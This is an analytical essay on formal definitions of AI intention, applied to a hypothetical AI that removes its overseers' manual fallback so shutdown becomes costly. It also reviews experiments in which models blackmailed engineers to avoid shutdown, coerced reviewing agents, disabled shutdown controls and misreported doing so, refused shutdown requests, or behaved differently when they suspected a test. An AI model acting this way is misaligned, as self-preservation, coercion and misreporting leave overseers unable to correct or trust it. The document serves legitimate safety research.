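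Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in its own model of the world. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have happened without the decision, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. The proof relies on minimality. If the other policy would have produced the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so that setting can't belong to a minimal set. So an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence, which resolves the case of the sleeping users.

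They also prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, which is a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. The criterion is sound and complete for intention too. On this account, intention covers means as well as ends. For example, a robot built to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist being switched off before it finishes.

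### The two removals compared

Take the baseline as the only comparison policy. The reward-seeking AI expects 1 from removing the fallback and 0.5 from the baseline. Suppose that shutdown would cost 6 when the fault appears even if the AI had left the fallback alone. The overseers would then let it run, and the baseline would also earn 1. The AI therefore intends the high cost of shutdown. By the same calculation, it intends the overseers' belief in that cost and its own continued running. (These verdicts and the figures for the shutdown case below are original calculations.)

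The AI intends these outcomes only when V is −5. If there was no fault, the overseers would have kept it on regardless of what shutdown cost, so the removal made no difference. The verdict is also the same if the AI hides its role in the removal.

In the side-effect variant, the AI gets 0.2 for ending the fallback and 0 for keeping it. Keeping it would still get 0 if the high cost or the continued running were guaranteed, so the AI intends neither. The graph supports the same conclusion, as it did for control incentives. Ward and colleagues give the parallel example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

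The definition therefore distinguishes deliberate removal from removal as a side effect, although the two look the same from outside and harm the overseers equally. Like the control incentive, however, the definition doesn't distinguish removal from repair by their goal, so a rule against intending to stay on would prohibit both.

A court might not accept Bob's defence, because lawyers also recognise *indirect intent*, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. If an AI ends the process for the saving, knowing that this raises the cost of shutdown to 6, it indirectly intends the rise. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent.

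The verdict on the side-effect variant also depends on the choice of variables. The AI intends to end the manual process, since that is how it saves money. If a single variable represents both the process and the cost of shutdown, the AI also intends the high cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the same problem with a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop, where it will hit one person and stop. Whoever diverts it intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends both if one variable represents them together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine one without the other. The model should therefore have two variables if the AI can represent the manual process ending while something else keeps shutdown free.

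The model is also supposed to represent what the AI believes. An AI that doesn't know the manual process makes shutdown free can't intend to make shutdown expensive by removing it. An AI that removes the process expecting the cost to rise to 6, when it actually rises to 4.9, intends to keep running but fails.

### Repair as the comparison

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that which outcomes a person counts as intending can depend on the reference set, the alternatives his action is compared with. A man takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way.

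Suppose the AI that removed the fallback could instead have repaired itself for the same reward of 1. If repair is the only alternative considered, the AI does not intend any effect of the removal, because repair was already as good without guaranteeing any outcome.

If the reference set contains both repair and the baseline, the two accounts may give different results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the AI's policy with the best policy in the set, which is repair, so the AI again has no intended outcome. Ward and colleagues require only that at least one policy in the set meet the condition, and their wording is unclear about whether minimality applies to that same policy or to the whole set. Their informal version compares one alternative at a time, which suggests the same policy. If so, the baseline can serve as the comparison, and the AI still intends the high cost.

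The first result is hard to accept as a verdict on the AI's conduct, because destroying the fallback seems worse, not more innocent, when the AI had a harmless way of staying on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner even suggest that the reference set include the "moral" choice, presumably repair in this case. In their defence, the AI had no reason to prefer removal to repair. We may object to its indifference, but that is a different complaint from saying it aimed to make shutdown a worse option.

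The disagreement also depends on an exact tie. Suppose repair carries a penalty of 0.1, so that repair earns 0.9, while the baseline is worth 1 if continued running is guaranteed. Under both accounts, the AI then intends to keep running and to avoid the penalty, which is its reason for choosing removal over repair.

### An AI with two motives

Real systems may gain in more than one way from ending the fallback. Suppose the AI's reward is 1 for running plus the saving of 0.2, so removal earns 1.2 and the baseline earns 0.5. Guaranteeing only that the AI keeps running raises the baseline to 1.0, and guaranteeing only the saving raises it to 0.7. Guaranteeing both raises it to 1.2, the reward for removal. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both outcomes, so the AI intends both, even though it would have ended the fallback for the saving alone.

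The result changes if ending the process also takes effort that lowers the AI's reward:

| Effort of ending the process | Reward for removal | Baseline with running guaranteed | Baseline with saving guaranteed | What the AI intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Both, because neither guarantee is enough alone |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Continued running only |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Both, because either guarantee is enough |

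In the middle row, the saving doesn't cover the effort, so only the prospect of running longer makes removal worthwhile. In the last row, neither benefit alone would cover the effort. The definition handles both of these rows well, but the first row, where either benefit alone would have been enough, is difficult.

Continued running provides 0.5 of the AI's total gain of 0.7, which supports the verdict. If a second sufficient reason cancelled the first, anyone could excuse a harmful plan by attaching a small saving to it. The same rule would also cancel the saving as a reason, since the AI would have ended the fallback just to keep running. The AI would then have acted for no reason, which was the problem with the simple test of Louis.

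The opposing argument is that the AI's interest in running made no difference to what it did. If designers eliminated that interest, the AI would still end the fallback, and the overseers would lose just as much. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a legal definition by the philosopher R. A. Duff, which requires that an agent want an outcome, believe that its act might bring it about, and act *because of* that belief. The mixed-motive AI meets the first two conditions, but it is debatable whether it meets the third. The verdict also doesn't depend on the strength of the motive. If the reward for running were 0.001 instead of 1, guaranteeing the saving alone would still leave the baseline slightly worse than removal, so the AI would still intend to keep running.

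The inclusive verdict seems better for predicting the AI's behaviour, because an AI that counts running as a benefit may act for that reason once the saving is gone. But designers can't tell from it that removing either motive would preserve the fallback. They need to know what the AI would do without each motive, as well as which outcomes it intends.

Even the inclusive verdict can disappear if the modeller leaves out a variable. Suppose the diagram has a node for whether the manual process exists, but includes the saving only as a term in a single reward node. Fixing the process as ended then raises the baseline to 1.2 by itself, because ending it brings both benefits. Guaranteeing continued running is not enough on its own and adds nothing once the process is fixed as ended, so running no longer belongs to any minimal set. The AI now counts as intending to end the process but not to keep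 running, although its behaviour and reward are the same.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this problem with a student who studies both for good grades and for the job they will bring. Their model classified getting the job as unintended until they added a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment.

### A test based on behaviour

Since nobody can easily read an AI's causal model, Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that needs only its behaviour. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, $\Gamma$, which assigns a policy to the original model $\mathcal{M}$ and to each altered version of it. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it, as part of a minimal set, changes the policy:

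$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}}).$$

This definition provably agrees with the first if the agent chooses an optimal policy in every altered version of the model and departs from the comparison policy only when doing so yields strictly more utility.

For the fallback, the obvious experiment is to guarantee that the AI will keep running and see whether it still ends the manual process. An AI that cares only about running should stop doing so. But an AI with two motives would continue, and so would one that cares only about the saving. To tell those two apart, the experimenters must also give the AI the saving whether or not it ends the process, and then offer both guarantees together. The table gives the predicted behaviour, with the reward for removal first and the reward for the baseline second:

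| What the AI is rewarded for | No guarantee | Running guaranteed | Saving guaranteed | Both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Ends it (1 v 0.5) | Keeps it (1 v 1) | Ends it (1 v 0.5) | Keeps it (1 v 1) |
| Saving | Ends it (0.2 v 0) | Ends it (0.2 v 0) | Keeps it (0.2 v 0.2) | Keeps it (0.2 v 0.2) |
| Both | Ends it (1.2 v 0.5) | Ends it (1.2 v 1.0) | Ends it (1.2 v 0.7) | Keeps it (1.2 v 1.2) |

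Whenever the AI keeps the process, the two rewards are equal, so the prediction depends on the second condition. An indifferent AI might end the process anyway. The experimenters can prevent this by adding a small penalty, such as 0.01, for ending it. They should also run the experiment in a simulation, because guaranteeing that a possibly faulty AI will keep running means its overseers can't turn it off.

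Near-optimal behaviour matters because a weak AI's failure to adjust may be unrelated to its goals. It might end the process out of habit, or not understand that it is now safe from shutdown. Telling a language model about the guarantee is probably better than leaving it to find out. In related experiments, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that models took fewer harmful actions to protect a goal when they had to discover more of the conflict for themselves.

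The guarantee must also change nothing else that the AI cares about. If its overseers promise never to switch it off, the AI might conclude that they trust it or are testing it, and either belief could change its behaviour. Finally, the experimenters must divide the situation into variables roughly as the AI does, or they may guarantee something that has no counterpart in its model.

### A game agent and GPT-4

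Ward and colleagues first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change course.

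They admit that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible in practice. The coin experiment therefore shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy. Anyone using the same shortcut would wrongly clear the AI with two motives, which still ends the fallback when only its running is guaranteed.

The demonstrations on GPT-4, then a leading language model, used single conversations. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin instead. By the definition, it had intended the user to get emergency help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

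The last demonstration went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the test result is wrong. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the result may be right.

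The first explanation seems more natural, but the conversation isn't enough to tell which is right, because the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and supplied a warning. Telling an AI "you will not be shut down even if you are faulty" might also do both. A control message that mentions shutdown without guaranteeing anything would help. If the AI changes its behaviour after both messages, the guarantee is probably not the reason.

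### Later uses of the definition

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the behavioural test into sets of multiple-choice questions. For example, a user might say they have a headache, and the model might suggest a painkiller. The researchers then added that the user had already taken one. If the model switched to another helpful suggestion, they counted its first answer as intended to help. Larger models generally scored higher, and the best approached a perfect score. These scores may partly measure comprehension, since a model can pass by not repeating advice that no longer applies.

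Another set of questions tested whether models intended unethical means. In one, the goal was to get the user a better job when the only suitable one belonged to their boss, and the options included spreading rumours about the boss. A model counted as intending the unethical outcome if it chose the rumours only when it seemed to need them. No model did so consistently, but two small Llama chat models usually chose the unethical option whether they needed it or not, so they counted as not intending it. An AI that ended the fallback under every guarantee would likewise count as not intending to, though it would do the same damage. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, a circularity the researchers acknowledge.

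Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a related comparison for deception, asking whether a model favours a falsehood more when the falsehood brings an advantage. He warns that random sampling may produce one answer even when the model scores a different answer higher. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of intention, and experimenters should compare many runs or the scores. He also distinguishes having an objective from originating it. The "banana" goal came from the instructions, and so would a goal of maximising running time if the model were told to pursue it.

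*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) instead proposes scoring how intentional a system is overall, by rating it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and averaging the ratings. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested the scheme. The score could help people decide how much supervision a system needs, but it doesn't identify what the system is aiming at. An AI that ends the fallback so that it stays on could get the same score as one that plans just as carefully to save money.

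*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was designed to cause it. The result can differ from that of testing the AI's own intent. Suppose a supplier rewards an AI for time spent running, only because the supplier wants a reliable service, and the AI ends the fallback to avoid shutdown. The AI intends to make shutdown expensive, but the supplier doesn't. If the supplier chose that reward to make the AI hard for customers to replace, both intend it.

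## What tests of AI systems show about influence through options

An experiment can show whether an AI influences people by changing their options only if it lets the AI change those options. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation kept the options fixed and measured what people believed. Other recent experiments let a model impose costs, make threats or interfere with controls, but none includes anything quite like the fallback.

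### Costs that one AI imposes on another

The nearest match is a study by Smith and colleagues in which AI agents tried to influence other AI agents. In three of its five environments, an agent needs a reviewing agent's approval for something the reviewer should reject: a product feature that breaks privacy rules, code with a hidden flaw, or a research report that departs from its registered plan. Six models took the influencer's role and three took the reviewer's.

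The instructions for each run permit the influencer to use only one of persuasion, deception or coercion. Only the coercion runs give it tools to file reports against the reviewer or put a named person's career at risk, and the reviewer receives an alert when it uses them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the influencer would lie or change the reviewer's options if it could do both. The two methods also overlap, since 42 per cent of the coercion transcripts contain a false claim, although the instructions forbade invented facts.

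The scoring separates each tactic from the others. One automated grader looks for threats, a second checks the agent's statements against the scenario's documents, and the tool log records which burdens the agent imposed. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in approvals across the three review settings.

| Method | Effect of instructing the agent to use it | Effect in runs where the agent tried it and broke no other rule |
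|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The last column is less reliable because it selects runs by what the agent did. Without this selection, the estimated effect of attempted coercion is 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction. All the figures also include the benefit of extra chances, because an agent trying to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection, while an ordinary applicant could not.

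Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every coercion run, whereas the two Claude models almost never did in the review settings. But the threats don't seem to explain the approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 won approval in 18 per cent of its coercion runs, as often as Kimi and more often than Gemini or Grok. Reviewers who approved after a threat never gave it as a reason, while those who rejected after one usually named the coercion and said that it had no bearing on their assessment. Smith and colleagues suggest that the accompanying arguments may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them an acceptable excuse for giving in to the threat.

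This doesn't show that overseers could disregard the loss of a fallback in the same way, because overseers deciding whether to shut down an AI are supposed to consider what would be lost by doing so. A reviewer is supposed to apply a standard whatever the consequences for itself, and the code-review policy explicitly excluded organisational consequences from judgements of how serious a flaw is.

Many of the penalties in the experiment also had a different structure. In 65 per cent of the coercion transcripts, the influencer used a tool to impose a penalty immediately. Suppose the AI in the worked case did this, inflicting a loss of 6 on its overseers whatever they decided. If the fault appeared, they would get −6 by shutting the AI down and −11 by letting it run, so they would still shut it down. (Figures for the shutdown case, here and below, are original calculations.) An unconditional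 punishment can influence a decision only by making people expect further punishment. Ending the fallback can influence the decision without that expectation, because the overseers incur the loss only if they shut the AI down.

The study's list of coercive techniques includes one that is closer to the fallback, in which the agent closes off the other party's chance to delay, revise or look for more information. Smith and colleagues define this technique but score only the four in which the agent threatens or imposes a penalty.

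The experiment tests whether one agent's actions can change another's decision, which is a precondition for an instrumental control incentive on that decision. It doesn't test for the incentive itself or for intention, because the researchers told the influencer what to achieve and how. They also gave it far more authority than most real agents would have, and they say their results don't show whether an agent could acquire such authority for itself.

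One of the other environments shows how a firm response can leave coercion with little benefit. Two agents negotiate a meeting time, and one of them can file damaging reports about the other side. Coercion raised that agent's chance of getting its favourite slot from 3 to 54 per cent, but 45 per cent of the negotiations ended with no meeting, so its average score rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely gave in. The coercion runs had a lower limit on turns than the others, so some of the failed negotiations might have ended in a deal with more turns. Still, the pattern resembles the case of overseers who commit to shutting down any AI that removes their fallback.

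### Threats against a decision-maker

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, models acted as agents inside fictional companies. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

Blackmail attaches a loss to one choice, as removing the fallback does. If the AI would carry out its threat, shutting it down really would bring a loss, as in the open-removal variant. If the AI is bluffing, the victim falsely believes shutdown would bring a loss, as in the false-report variant. Under the conditions in *Human Control*, a sincere threat can violate caution and a successful bluff can violate vigilance. An experiment that ends when the model sends its message doesn't show whether the threat was sincere.

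Those conditions also treat the overseers as a single party with a single utility, an assumption that matters in cases of blackmail. If an AI threatened to expose an engineer's secret, carrying out the threat could ruin the engineer but do the company very little harm. Shutdown would still be acceptable by the company's utility, so the AI would pass the caution test even though the one person able to order the shutdown no longer dared to.

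A company can stop blackmail from working by giving the decision to somebody else, but this doesn't help with a lost fallback, because the next person would face the same loss of 6. That loss also doesn't depend on whether the AI is willing to carry out a threat, and it lasts until somebody rebuilds the manual process.

Blackmail experiments can come close to the behavioural test of intention, which is whether an agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed. Removing the plan to replace the model all but guarantees that the model will keep running. If the blackmail then stops, the model was probably blackmailing to keep running. If the company's plans also conflict with a goal given to the model, the model may have two motives, so the experimenters would need runs with the replacement plan alone, the goal conflict alone, both and neither. They would also need a control scenario that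 mentions replacement but makes clear that it won't happen to this model, in case the mention alone triggers blackmail by evoking familiar stories about machines that fight back.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that it never blackmails anyone. This is good evidence that training can remove a particular behaviour, but it comes from the developer's own test, and the blackmail scenario is now so well known that a new model might recognise it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that models in the original experiments already behaved differently depending on whether they thought they were being evaluated.

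A perfect score also doesn't show whether a model would keep the fallback available, since a model could learn never to threaten anyone and still retire a manual process. Anthropic has since published a follow-up with examples of other failures in simulated deployments, where agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. The first three affect what people can find out about an agent's work, so they are cases of changing beliefs.

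### Whether models act for the advantage

*Instrumental Choices* sets seven office or computing tasks, each with an official way to do the work and a shortcut. In one task, the agent can cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team. In two others, it can interfere with controls that are about to shut down a computing job or a machine. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86.

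Two of the versions permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one of them. Models used the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. The published differences imply a drop from 17 runs in 210 to 1. So models mostly took the shortcut because it would help with the task.

This is close to the simple idea that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from. To run Ward and colleagues' test instead, the researchers would have to leave the shortcut useful and tell the model that the task would succeed whichever route it took. Both versions permit the shortcut, so the comparison doesn't show whether models break rules to gain an advantage.

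Better evidence on rule-breaking comes from the version in which the shortcut is forbidden and the official route doesn't work. Use of the shortcut rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm from the transcripts, the model had tried the official route first.

When these models could get the same reward by an honest or a harmful route, they nearly always took the honest one, whereas the AI in the worked case is indifferent between the two. If the same holds for shutdown, an AI that can repair its fault is much less likely to interfere with the fallback than one that can't. A test that always offers repair could then make a dangerous system look safe.

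In some runs, a model changed the facts and then gave a false account of the change, as in concealed removal. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the controls that would have shut down a job, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches don't establish deliberate deception.

None of the seven tasks measures how a shortcut affects a person's later decision. An agent that disables a shutdown control violates obedience, but it doesn't make using a working control less attractive. The agents were trying to finish assigned tasks, so the results don't show whether a model would try to keep running when it had no task to finish.

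### Tests of obedience

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measure obedience more directly. They take a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a shutdown request partway through and record the model's next response. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, ask for a check that the request is genuine, or carry on working. They tested seven models on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with real developers.

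The experimenters insert the request whatever the agent has done beforehand, so inserting it is very nearly the intervention do(H = 0) in the definition of obedience. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent on any benchmark. Obedience in the formal sense requires certainty, so even these low rates fall short of it. The test also records only the model's answer, which corresponds to the AI's decision $D_2$ in *Human Control*, and not whether everything has really stopped, which is $S$.

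Doubt about who sent the request explains only part of the resistance. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. When Qwen had no means of checking, its non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5 per cent. Some models made the opposite error and obeyed forged requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials when the request was a forgery planted in the data it was reading, so a high rate of compliance may partly reflect a readiness to obey anyone.

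No scenario lets a model change what would be lost in a shutdown. Some models did point out something that would already be lost, such as finished work they had not yet submitted. An operator might want to know that before confirming the request. But no operator reads the reply or reconsiders in this test, so it can't show whether the information would have changed a decision.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge the larger gap, that an agent could manipulate its operator into never requesting a shutdown and still count as fully compliant. An AI that had ended the fallback months earlier would also count as fully compliant, provided that it stopped when told to. The researchers propose giving agents some influence over whether a request is sent, for example by placing the shutdown mechanism where the agent can tamper with it. That would detect sabotage of the mechanism, but to detect removal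 of the fallback, the simulated workplace would also have to contain something that people depend on when they use the mechanism.

Their work does help with the problem of models that recognise a test. They asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the ones built from real developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for genuine deployment transcripts. The tested models may have noticed more or less than these outside judges did. Smith and colleagues tried to control for recognition only by giving their agents neutral job titles. In *Instrumental Choices*, a search of the transcripts found only 11 clear mentions of being tested, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

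### Dependence that nobody planned

Shutdown can also become more disruptive for users without any strategy on the AI's part. In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers who normally used language models went without them for a time. All of them said that using the models had held back their skills, and many felt unable to work without them. One called themself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

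Another participant said they wouldn't have joined the study if they had had a coding assignment during that period. They would have refused to give up the AI because going without it would have set them back too much, and the missing fallback affects the overseers in the same way. This also suggests that a study of voluntary withdrawal will tend to miss the most dependent people.

Side-effect removal is the closest of the six variants, and caution is the relevant condition. But the study relies on self-reports and doesn't measure how much worse people's work became or test whether a model encouraged the dependence. It shows that any experiment on the subject needs a comparison group, because people may lose the ability to do without an AI even when it isn't trying to keep them as users.

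### An experiment on the fallback

None of these studies tests whether overseers still ask for shutdown after an AI has reduced their alternatives or made them more dependent on it over time. A two-stage test of this could be based on the six variants.

The first stage would measure the effect on overseers. They should be people whose payment depends on the outcome, and not AI reviewers with instructions to ignore costs. The experimenters would assign each group one of the variants at random. They would keep the chance and severity of the fault the same for everyone, apart from the change that repair makes, and fix the numbers so that the lie and all three removals lead to the same choice. After the overseers decided, the experimenters would tell them everything the AI had done and let them decide again. If the overseers simply compare costs, the results should look like this:

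| Variant | First request if the fault appears | Request after full disclosure | Overseers' utility if someone forces a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Shut down | Shut down | 0 |
| False report | Carry on | Shut down | 0 |
| Open removal | Carry on | Carry on | −6 |
| Concealed removal | Carry on | Carry on | −6 |
| Side-effect removal | Carry on | Carry on | −6 |
| Repair | No fault left; carry on | Carry on | 0 |

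If, contrary to these predictions, people shut down an AI that openly removed the fallback but kept one that concealed its role, that would show that concealment matters in practice, and the difference between the two groups would show how much.

The experimenters would record the overseers' pay, what the overseers thought would be lost in a shutdown, and who they thought was responsible. They should also force a shutdown in a random sample of runs, whatever the overseers asked for. Those runs would show whether the AI stops (obedience) and how well off people are afterwards (caution). To measure vigilance, the experimenters would compare each of the overseers' requests with the choice that would have been better given the facts.

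In the second stage, the AI would choose for itself. Its reward for running would be the same whether it lied, removed the fallback or made a repair. Some runs would leave out the repair option, since models in *Instrumental Choices* took forbidden shortcuts mainly when the honest route was closed. Other runs would add the four combinations of guarantees from the behavioural test of intention, to distinguish deliberate removal of the fallback from removal as a side effect. The AI would also need a normal reason to consider retiring the manual process, and permission to do so in some runs but not others. Otherwise the experiment would mostly measure whether it follows rules. The experiment would need many runs, because 200 in each condition would produce only about ten removals if models removed the fallback about as often as they took shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

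Dependence would take longer to test. Over many rounds, the AI could decide how much of the work to explain to the staff, how much to document and how much to do alone. At intervals the experimenters would switch it off and measure how well the staff managed, which would show how much a shutdown would actually disrupt the work at that point. Staff would probably lose some skill with any capable assistant, so the experiment would need to compare an AI that gains from staying in use with an equally capable one that doesn't, both doing the same work. If the staff's ability to manage alone declines faster with the first AI, and the difference disappears once its continued use is guaranteed, the AI was making itself harder to replace in order to stay in use.
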